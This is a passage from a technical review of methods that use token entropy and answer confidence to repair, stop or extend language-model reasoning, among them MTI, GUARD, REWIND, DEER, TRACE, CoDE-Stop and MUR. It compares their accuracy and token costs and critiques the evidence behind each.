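DeepSeek gained 9.3 points, but about a third of that came from GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. Without guidance, greedy decoding often made the model repeat itself on these questions, and it scored only 29.3%, compared with 51.5% with MTI. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stopping the repetition, which doesn't require finding a mistake in the reasoning. The other four models gained between 0.9 and 3.4 points.

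MTI adds little computing time. Qwen 3 (14B) took 4,547 seconds to complete five benchmarks without guidance, 4,551 with MTI at a threshold of 1.0, 5,289 at a threshold of 0.5, and 12,411 with guidance at every token. The researchers attribute the small increases under MTI to shorter reasoning, which offsets the time spent on extra predictions.

The closest test of other positions was an experiment with Qwen 3 (8B) on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, each attempted eight times. Accuracy was 73.8% without guidance, 73.3% with guidance at every token, 78.3% with guidance only where entropy was above 1.5, and 71.7% with guidance only where entropy was 1.5 or lower. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025), which uses a different method, similarly describes intervention at low entropy as high-risk with low returns.

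This comparison supports leaving confident tokens alone, but it did not include adjusting tokens at random positions. Only about 1.9% of tokens were above the entropy threshold, so the low-entropy version adjusted roughly fifty times as many tokens as the high-entropy version. A matched test would adjust a random 1.9% of tokens.

Even a matched test would be hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues found that guidance rarely changed the model's first choice at low-entropy tokens. Most tokens have low entropy, so adjusting random ones would do almost nothing. High entropy marks places where a small adjustment can change the text, so it would help in choosing where to intervene even if it had no special connection with mistakes.

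The gains on AIME are also small compared with the variation between settings. The rise from 73.8% to 78.3% is 11 more correct answers out of 240. With a threshold of 2.0, guidance affected only 0.01% of Ling-mini's tokens, yet accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, so differences of about five points may be partly chance. DeepSeek scored 54.2% without guidance, 51.7% with a threshold of 0.5, and 62.9% with a threshold of 1.0.

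The added words can help even when they don't mention an error. Replacing "OUTPUT ERROR" with "apple", or with positive phrases such as "OUTPUT CORRECT", still gave better results than no guidance, though the improvement was smaller. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any disturbance at an uncertain token.

### Trying alternatives at paragraph breaks

Zhu and colleagues found that entropy jumps at the first invalid segment of a trace, and they built a method called GUARD on that finding. GUARD checks the entropy of only the first token in each new paragraph. If it is higher than 90% of the token entropies so far, GUARD generates three 200-token continuations. One is the model's ordinary continuation, another starts with "Wait," and the third starts with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time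 Reasoning* (2025) describes a related method that goes back to the uncertain token itself and starts several branches there.

GUARD can run live because the threshold depends only on text the model has already written. But the first token of a paragraph may often have high entropy for harmless reasons. Choosing the least uncertain continuation is also risky, since Zhao's pilot found that models can become more certain as they settle on a wrong answer.

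GUARD also has a part that does not use uncertainty. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit, GUARD stops branching, and if the model is about to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning instead.

The next table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last column shows the results of majority voting among four complete solutions.

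| Model | Unaided | GUARD | Voting among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 36.2% (6,600) | 45.0% (7,300) | 42.6% (24,400) |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (7B) | 51.3% (6,000) | 59.8% (6,700) | 53.4% (21,800) |
| QwQ (32B) | 61.8% (6,600) | 71.3% (7,500) | 63.1% (21,800) |

GUARD raised accuracy by 8.5 to 9.5 points and used 11% to 14% more tokens. It also raised the average score of Llama 3.1, a non-reasoning model, from 19.6% to 26.7% on five mathematics benchmarks.

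These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so a few problems in a small one can have a large effect. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 33.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 by solving eight more of the 30 problems, and this accounts for 3.3 points of its 8.5-point average gain. The comparison with other methods also probably contains an error, because the scores for Entro-duction, another method that uses entropy, are almost identical across all three models.

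Much of GUARD's benefit depends on its late-stage rule, which doesn't use uncertainty. Without the rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unaided model. The researchers did not test the rule without branching, so it is unclear how much it would achieve alone. It might account for most of the gain, or it might mainly keep the longer traces that branching produces from reaching the token limit. Traces averaged 7,900 tokens without the rule and 6,700 with it.

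GUARD also benefited from being able to continue its reasoning unchanged after an alarm. When Zhu and colleagues removed that option, so that every alarm forced the model to reconsider, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 54.3%. This fits Theron's finding that doubt after a sound step can do more harm than doubt after a wrong step does good, depending on how many alarms are right. *SPREG* (2026) tries to limit over-correction by requiring a waiting period between repairs.

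When Zhu and colleagues raised the trigger threshold from the 90th percentile to the 95th, accuracy fell to 54.8%, and lowering it to the 85th gave 58.0%. Changing the threshold changes the number of interventions as well as their positions. They did not try the same three continuations at randomly chosen paragraph breaks, so GUARD's results don't show whether using entropy to choose the places works better than choosing them at random.

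### The same repair at random positions

Ding and colleagues made this comparison with REWIND, which extends an existing method called Power Sampling. Power Sampling cuts a response at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It does this ten times for each of up to 16 blocks of text. REWIND adds an eleventh revision to each block and uses the model's uncertainty to choose where to cut.

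To choose where to cut, REWIND first finds the token with the highest entropy. The unstable choice may come slightly before this peak, so REWIND checks that token and the five before it for the largest rise in entropy from one token to the next. It then moves the cut back to the nearest punctuation mark or other natural break within ten tokens, if there is one.

The researchers tested several ways to place the extra revision, using Qwen2.5-Math (7B) on MATH500:

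| Where the extra revision starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra revision | 72.6% |
| A random natural break anywhere in the text | 73.2% |
| The natural break before the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| The natural break before a random token near the peak | 75.2% |
| The largest rise near the peak, without moving to a break | 75.0% |
| The natural break before the largest rise near the peak | 77.6% |

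Every version except the first had the same number of revisions and the same rule for accepting them. The extra revision alone added 0.6 points, and using entropy to choose its position added another 4.4 points, or 22 problems out of 500. This comparison is much better evidence than a gain over an unaided model, because it gives a random extra attempt the same chance to help.

The evidence that the exact restart position matters is weaker. Restarting at the largest rise in entropy beat restarting at a random position near the peak by 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and chance could explain part of that. Moving the restart position to a natural break added 2.6 points. Restarting just before the peak did slightly worse than restarting at a random position nearby, so going back to the most uncertain token may not be the best use of entropy.

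The extra revision can lower accuracy if its position is chosen using a poor signal. On GSM8K, choosing the position by entropy raised accuracy from 79.5% without the extra revision to 84.3%. Choosing it by how similar in meaning the three most probable tokens were lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

REWIND requires much more computation than the other methods. It generated 9.3 times as many tokens as a single response, compared with 8.8 times for Power Sampling without the extra revision. The entropy-guided revision adds little computation, but these results show its benefit only when it is combined with many random revisions.

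In other studies, a stronger model makes the repair. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a 600-million-parameter Qwen model write most of the text, while an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model replaced about 8% of the tokens, one at a time, where the two models disagreed most. With these replacements, the small model recovered most of the larger one's reasoning ability. The replacement points overlapped strongly with the small model's high-entropy points, and many came early, when the model was planning its approach.

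*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with models before and after reinforcement learning. Wherever the original model's entropy was above 1.2, the researchers replaced its token with the trained model's. This changed only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, but the original model then matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair of models and came close in another.

These results suggest that entropy can be used to find places where a better choice matters. They don't show that a model can make that choice itself, because a more capable model supplied the replacement tokens. An uncertain token can also be worth replacing when it isn't a mistake, for instance if it commits the model to a plan it is unlikely to complete.

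### Failures that remain after going back

Zhu and colleagues tested how often a model could recover if it returned to exactly the right place. In their labelled traces, they had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before the first error. About 21% of all traces failed at first but reached the right answer in at least one new continuation, while another 52% failed at first and in every continuation. So only about 29% of the failing traces recovered. A monitor would also have to recognise which continuation was right.

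Ding and colleagues inspected the 22.4% of MATH500 problems that REWIND still got wrong and found that most of these failures came from unsuccessful repairs. In about a third of them (7.6% of all problems), the model was confidently wrong and entropy had no clear spike. In the rest (14.8%), entropy spiked, but rewriting did not lead to the right answer. MATH500 does not label the first wrong step, so some of those spikes may have been far from the actual mistake.

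Repairs also made some right answers wrong. In an average run, REWIND corrected 46 answers that Power Sampling alone got wrong, but missed 21 that Power Sampling got right. Some changes in each direction probably come from random sampling.

Entropy may be most useful for catching mistakes that the model can fix. Ding and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question and found that wrong responses had higher entropy on questions the model usually answered correctly than on questions it nearly always got wrong. A high-entropy alarm may therefore be more likely on a question where another attempt would succeed, while many errors on questions beyond the model's ability would not trigger an alarm.

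## Stopping or extending reasoning according to confidence

A monitor can also use uncertainty to decide how long a model reasons. It can end the reasoning once the model looks confident in a trial answer, or use extra computation on steps that look unusually uncertain. Most research on this aims to save tokens, but stopping early also changes which answers are wrong. It can keep a right answer the model would later have abandoned, or a wrong one it would have corrected.

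### Stopping at a confident trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, developed a method called DEER, which later studies often use as a baseline. DEER watches for the word "Wait", which often marks a switch to a new line of thought. It replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer. DEER then takes the highest probability at each of the answer's n tokens and averages them:

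confidence = (1/n) Σ max p(v)

If the confidence is above a threshold such as 0.95, DEER ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from "Wait". A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93 has a confidence of 0.96, so DEER would end the reasoning.

The table shows accuracy with full reasoning and with DEER for four sizes of distilled DeepSeek model. The change in reasoning length is in brackets.

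| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 89.2 → 88.6 (−54%) | 87.5 → 87.5 (−25%) | 48.5 → 59.1 (−41%) | 56.7 → 63.3 (−34%) | 70.5 → 74.6 (−37%) |
| 14B | 86.0 → 87.0 (−43%) | 82.5 → 77.5 (−49%) | 52.0 → 52.5 (−41%) | 50.0 → 60.0 (−42%) | 67.6 → 69.3 (−43%) |
| 7B | 86.0 → 87.4 (−44%) | 70.0 → 82.5 (−35%) | 24.8 → 27.3 (−34%) | 26.7 → 33.3 (−15%) | 51.9 → 57.6 (−30%) |
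| 1.5B | 68.4 → 73.2 (−49%) | 42.5 → 47.5 (−28%) | 5.6 → 6.6 (−33%) | 20.0 → 20.0 (−21%) | 34.1 → 36.9 (−31%) |

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) used 11 models and 10 benchmarks in the version published at the ICLR conference. They report that reasoning was 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average and accuracy was 0.3% to 5.0% higher.

The gains in the table partly reflect a weak baseline. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model scored 5.6%, so many of its traces must have ended without a usable answer. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and in the full trace of one of their own examples, the model kept rechecking two conflicting results and never gave an answer. As with MTI, some of the gain may therefore come from ending such loops.

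A later comparison supports this explanation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with sampling instead of greedy decoding. With full reasoning, the model scored 49.0% on GPQA and 50.0% on AIME 2024, about twice its scores in the table. DEER was then no more accurate than full reasoning across five benchmarks (57.9% against 58.0%), but it still used 21.5% fewer tokens.

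DEER's results also depend on where it checks confidence. When it checked the 14-billion-parameter model at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but length fell by only 31% rather than 43%. The stretches of reasoning between checks were about 3.5 times longer, so each trial answer was based on more reasoning.

In long answers such as computer programs, a few uncertain tokens can have little effect on the average probability. If 95 of a program's 100 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the five that matter have 0.5, the average is 0.97, which is above a threshold of 0.95. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing only the key tokens with the threshold.

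### Later tests of DEER

Several teams have found that DEER loses accuracy on other models. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested stopping at a single confident step on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME problems. An 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model had an accuracy of 0.44 with this rule and 0.55 with full reasoning.

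The same paper reports a smaller loss for DEER, which averages 51.4% on those four benchmarks with the same model, compared with 55.4% for full reasoning. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the exact rule or threshold.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses, of 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, on three Qwen 3 models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten stopping methods by replaying each one on the same full reasoning trace for each question. On mathematics and science, DEER lost between 1.7 and 11.6 points across five newer models. On questions that test for factual errors, DEER scored 46.5% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, below the 52.4% the model scored with no reasoning. The audit used default settings for methods that need no training, so tuning might reduce some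 of these losses.

The savings are also less certain than the shorter traces suggest, because every trial answer uses tokens. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out that DEER's published savings exclude these tokens. Min and colleagues counted them and found that, on GPQA, a Nemotron model used more than four times as many tokens with DEER as without it. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DEER shortened MATH-500 responses by 42% but raised the time per response from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Yang and colleagues had measured time savings of 43% to 47%, but with slower serving software.

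A model forced to stop reasoning sometimes continues in its final answer. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by looking for words such as "wait" and "hmm" in answers given after a forced stop. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 showed signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of its answers after the earliest stops, while gpt-oss-20b showed almost none.

### Pooling evidence over several steps

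Li and colleagues' response is TRACE, which requires both agreement and confidence over a window of recent steps. The model gives a trial answer after each step. For each answer a in a window of k steps, TRACE calculates:

consistency(a) = number of steps that gave a / k

confidence(a) = average confidence over the steps that gave a

score(a) = α · consistency(a) + (1 − α) · confidence(a)

TRACE calculates confidence at each step as one minus the average entropy of the answer's tokens, after rescaling that entropy to run from 0 to 1. It stops the reasoning when the highest score passes a threshold.

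Suppose four steps give the answers 37, 46, 46 and 46, with confidences of 0.99, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. A rule that stops at the first step with confidence above 0.95 returns 37. With α = 0.5, TRACE gives 37 a score of 0.62 and 46 a score of 0.80. The second term in TRACE's score, which Li and colleagues describe as a confidence trajectory, is a plain average, so rising and falling confidence can produce the same score.

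The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the share of full-reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 80.5% | 76.3% (74%) | 79.3% (70%) |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 76.9% | 73.4% (80%) | 75.7% (74%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 75.6% (81%) | 80.7% (78%) |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek (8B) | 62.7% | 57.9% (84%) | 61.2% (79%) |

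TRACE recovered most of DEER's loss but was still 1.2 to 2.0 points below full reasoning.

*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDE-Stop, which is also meant to detect traces that are unlikely to reach a correct answer. On AIME problems, traces with right answers averaged 12,000 tokens and those with wrong answers more than 25,000. Confidence in the trial answer tended to rise in both groups, so confidence distinguished them better early in the trace than late.

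CoDE-Stop therefore has two reasons to stop. One is a confident trial answer, with a threshold that starts at 0.9 and rises over the first two steps. The other is accumulated instability. If c is the confidence at each step, CoDE-Stop marks step i as unstable when

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left side is the next confidence if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which counts as unstable, while a steady 0.65 does not. At step k, each unstable step i adds ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) + 1 to a score, where Tᵢ is the token position of step i. At token 8,000, an unstable step at token 1,000 contributes 3.08 and one at token 4,000 contributes 1.69. CoDE-Stop ends the reasoning when the score reaches a limit.

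Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop uses 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning. Some of the saving comes from length alone, because unstable steps add up in a long trace. When they rescaled the weights to sum to one, the saving almost disappeared. But CoDE-Stop also used fewer tokens on wrong traces than a version of DEER with a 40-step limit, at the same accuracy, so the confidence pattern also contributes.

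The method did much worse in Nguyen and colleagues' audit. Accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 82.4% to 60.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.2% to 53.2% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. One possible reason is that the limit on instability has to match the typical trace length, which varies between models and tasks.

When instability triggers the stop, the model still has to answer, even though the instability is evidence that its reasoning is going badly. Passing that evidence on as a warning would make more sense for catching errors.

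### Spending more on uncertain steps

Momentum uncertainty-guided reasoning, developed by Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MUR*, decides where to add computation instead of where to stop. It calculates the average surprisal m of each step and compares it with a running average M of the earlier steps:

Mₜ = αMₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)mₜ

Recent steps count most, because each new step multiplies the weight of every earlier one by α. MUR spends extra computation on step t when

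exp(mₜ) > exp(Mₜ₋₁) / γ

which is the same as mₜ > Mₜ₋₁ + ln(1/γ). With γ = 0.9, a step has to exceed the running average by 0.105 nats. If the average is 0.20, a step at 0.35 triggers extra work and one at 0.28 doesn't.

The running average starts at zero, so the formula also triggers extra work on early steps that are not unusually uncertain. For example, if every step has a surprisal of 0.30 and both α and γ are 0.9, the first ten steps all trigger extra work.

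The extra work can take several forms. In guided search, the model writes several versions of the step and the system keeps the best one. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3, averaged over MATH-500, two years of AIME and GPQA:

| Steps that get extra computation | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 2,662 |
| All | 31.6% | 11,086 |
| Those above the plain average of earlier steps | 31.0% | 5,634 |
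| Those that MUR selects | 33.3% | 3,304 |

Yan and colleagues report that, across models and types of extra work, MUR used over 45% less computation than adding computation at every step and was 0.33 to 3.46 points more accurate. It used 24% more tokens than ordinary reasoning in this example. These counts cover only the model that writes the reasoning, so they leave out the second model that some forms of extra work need.

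About 1.4 points of MUR's 1.65-point lead over treating every step come from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 27.3% to 32.8%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference of 11 questions out of 198 is weak evidence that MUR chose the right steps. It gained less than half a point on each of the other three benchmarks. The evidence that MUR saves tokens is stronger, since it matched the accuracy of treating every step while using less than a third as many tokens.

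### What a statistical guarantee covers

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to stop the model when a question has no answer, for instance because a necessary number is missing. The system can then respond with "I don't know" or a request for clarification. They compared traces for 400 solvable problems with traces for altered versions that lacked information, and collected 102 telltale phrases such as "impossible to determine".

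Every 250 tokens, their main rule calculates how many of these phrases have appeared per token so far, and it stops the reasoning if that rate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they record the highest rate in each of n traces on answerable questions, much as Sadhuka and colleagues did with alarm scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these maxima, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted rate of false stops. With 99 traces and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest. If a new trace on an answerable question comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. Only the top five exceed the threshold, so the chance of a false stop is 5%.

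The guarantee is that the monitor will stop a new trace on an answerable question with probability at most α, however often it checks. The new trace and the calibration traces must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee does not cover:

- whether the answer is right when the monitor lets the model finish
- how often the monitor stops on unanswerable questions
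- questions of a different kind from those used for calibration
- any particular question or calibration sample, since α is an average over both

Xie and colleagues also propose a rule based on the time between phrases. This rule has no such guarantee for finite samples, because it relies on an approximation for long traces and a correction that assumes the checks are independent.

The main rule was calibrated on GSM8K and then tested on four sets of problems. DEER's confidence score was also used in the same procedure. The table shows averages over 12 models.

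| Problems | Phrases: false stops | Phrases: unanswerable questions caught | DEER score: false stops | DEER score: unanswerable questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 5.1% | 37.3% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 16.7% | 62.3% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 2.6% | 75.3% | 20.2% | 52.6% |

Only GSM-MC resembles the calibration problems. On MiP and MMLU, false stops rose to between 17% and 20% with DEER's score, although the mathematics behind the threshold was the same. The phrases transferred better, but this is an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, statistical stopping barely changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and saved few tokens, as expected from a rule designed not to stop on answerable questions.

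*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives a different guarantee, which limits the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right but early stopping gets wrong. If the limit is 5% and full reasoning gets 80 of 100 questions right, early stopping may lose at most 5 of those 80 right answers. In the paper's tests, a stopping rule calibrated on one task and used on another exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task brought the losses back within the limit.

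### Settling on an answer and being right

Stopping rules are based on the assumption that a stable, confident trial answer is good enough to submit. Mo and colleagues tested the stability part of this assumption in a preregistered study. They recorded full traces from two models on three mathematics benchmarks and asked for trial answers at intervals of 64 tokens or more. They then replayed the traces under 3,520 rules that stop reasoning when recent trial answers agree.

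None of the rules met any of the three standards set in advance. The most cautious standard allowed a loss of at most one percentage point and required savings of at least 10% of tokens. No rule that stayed within that loss saved more than 0.2%.

On one problem, the model answered 37 at ten checks in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule that stops reasoning after three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256. The early 37 may have been only a guess, because the model had to give an answer at each check. When Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to ask for an answer from the same partial reasoning, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

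Confidence was a much better signal than agreement. In the same study, DEER passed all three standards, and its most cautious setting saved 28.2% of tokens with a loss of 0.33 points. It also passed on held-out problems and on two models not used to choose the threshold. Some of the advantage came from checking at natural breaks in the reasoning. But even at the original checkpoints, replacing agreement with confidence raised the largest token saving with at most a one-point loss from 0.2% to 13.9%.

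This result is more favourable to DEER than most of the later tests. Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds and used a version that submits the trial answer directly, and both choices may have helped.

An overall accuracy figure combines two opposite effects. Stopping gains an answer when the trial answer is right but the finished trace would have been wrong, and it loses one when the reverse is true. For four of DEER's original tests, the published totals make it possible to separate them:

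| Model and benchmark | Right only with early stopping | Right only with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, AMC 2023 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, GPQA | 26 | 25 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, AIME 2024 | 5 | 2 |

On GPQA, 51 outcomes changed, for a net gain of one question. Some of the gains may also come from traces that never finished, as in the example of endless rechecking, rather than from right answers that the model abandoned.

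The balance is far worse for stopping on agreement. Mo and colleagues examined a rule that needed 12 matching answers and saved 32% of tokens. Among traces that finished within the token limit, it stopped 216 times on an answer that the model later changed. In 155 of these cases it kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, and in 16 it kept a right answer that the model would have abandoned. In the other 45, both the early answer and the final one were wrong. Counting unfinished traces as wrong raises the number of right answers kept from 16 to 57, still far below 155.

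Models sometimes reach a right answer and then lose it as they keep reasoning, but in mathematics this happens too rarely for early stopping to gain much. Nguyen and colleagues took points where one stopping method gave a right answer and checked the answers that other methods gave later in the same trace. On MATH-500, 1.6% to 5.2% of the later answers were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 6.0% to 19.5% on GPQA. Some of these reversals are sampling noise, but a separate test with repeated answers at random positions found more reversals than noise would explain. Most methods failed more often by stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer than by continuing past a right answer that it later lost.

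In other errors, the model has already settled on a wrong answer by the time a monitor could act, so neither stopping nor extending its reasoning changes the outcome. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in 33.8% of a model's errors on questions about images, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and ranked that option first at every later check. Two of Mo and colleagues' annotators found similar errors when they labelled 134 cases in which trial answers agreed on a wrong value. The model had truly settled on that value in 24.6% of the cases. In another 56.7%, it had not yet reached a conclusion, so more reasoning could still have helped. The remaining 18.7% came from the format of the trial answer.
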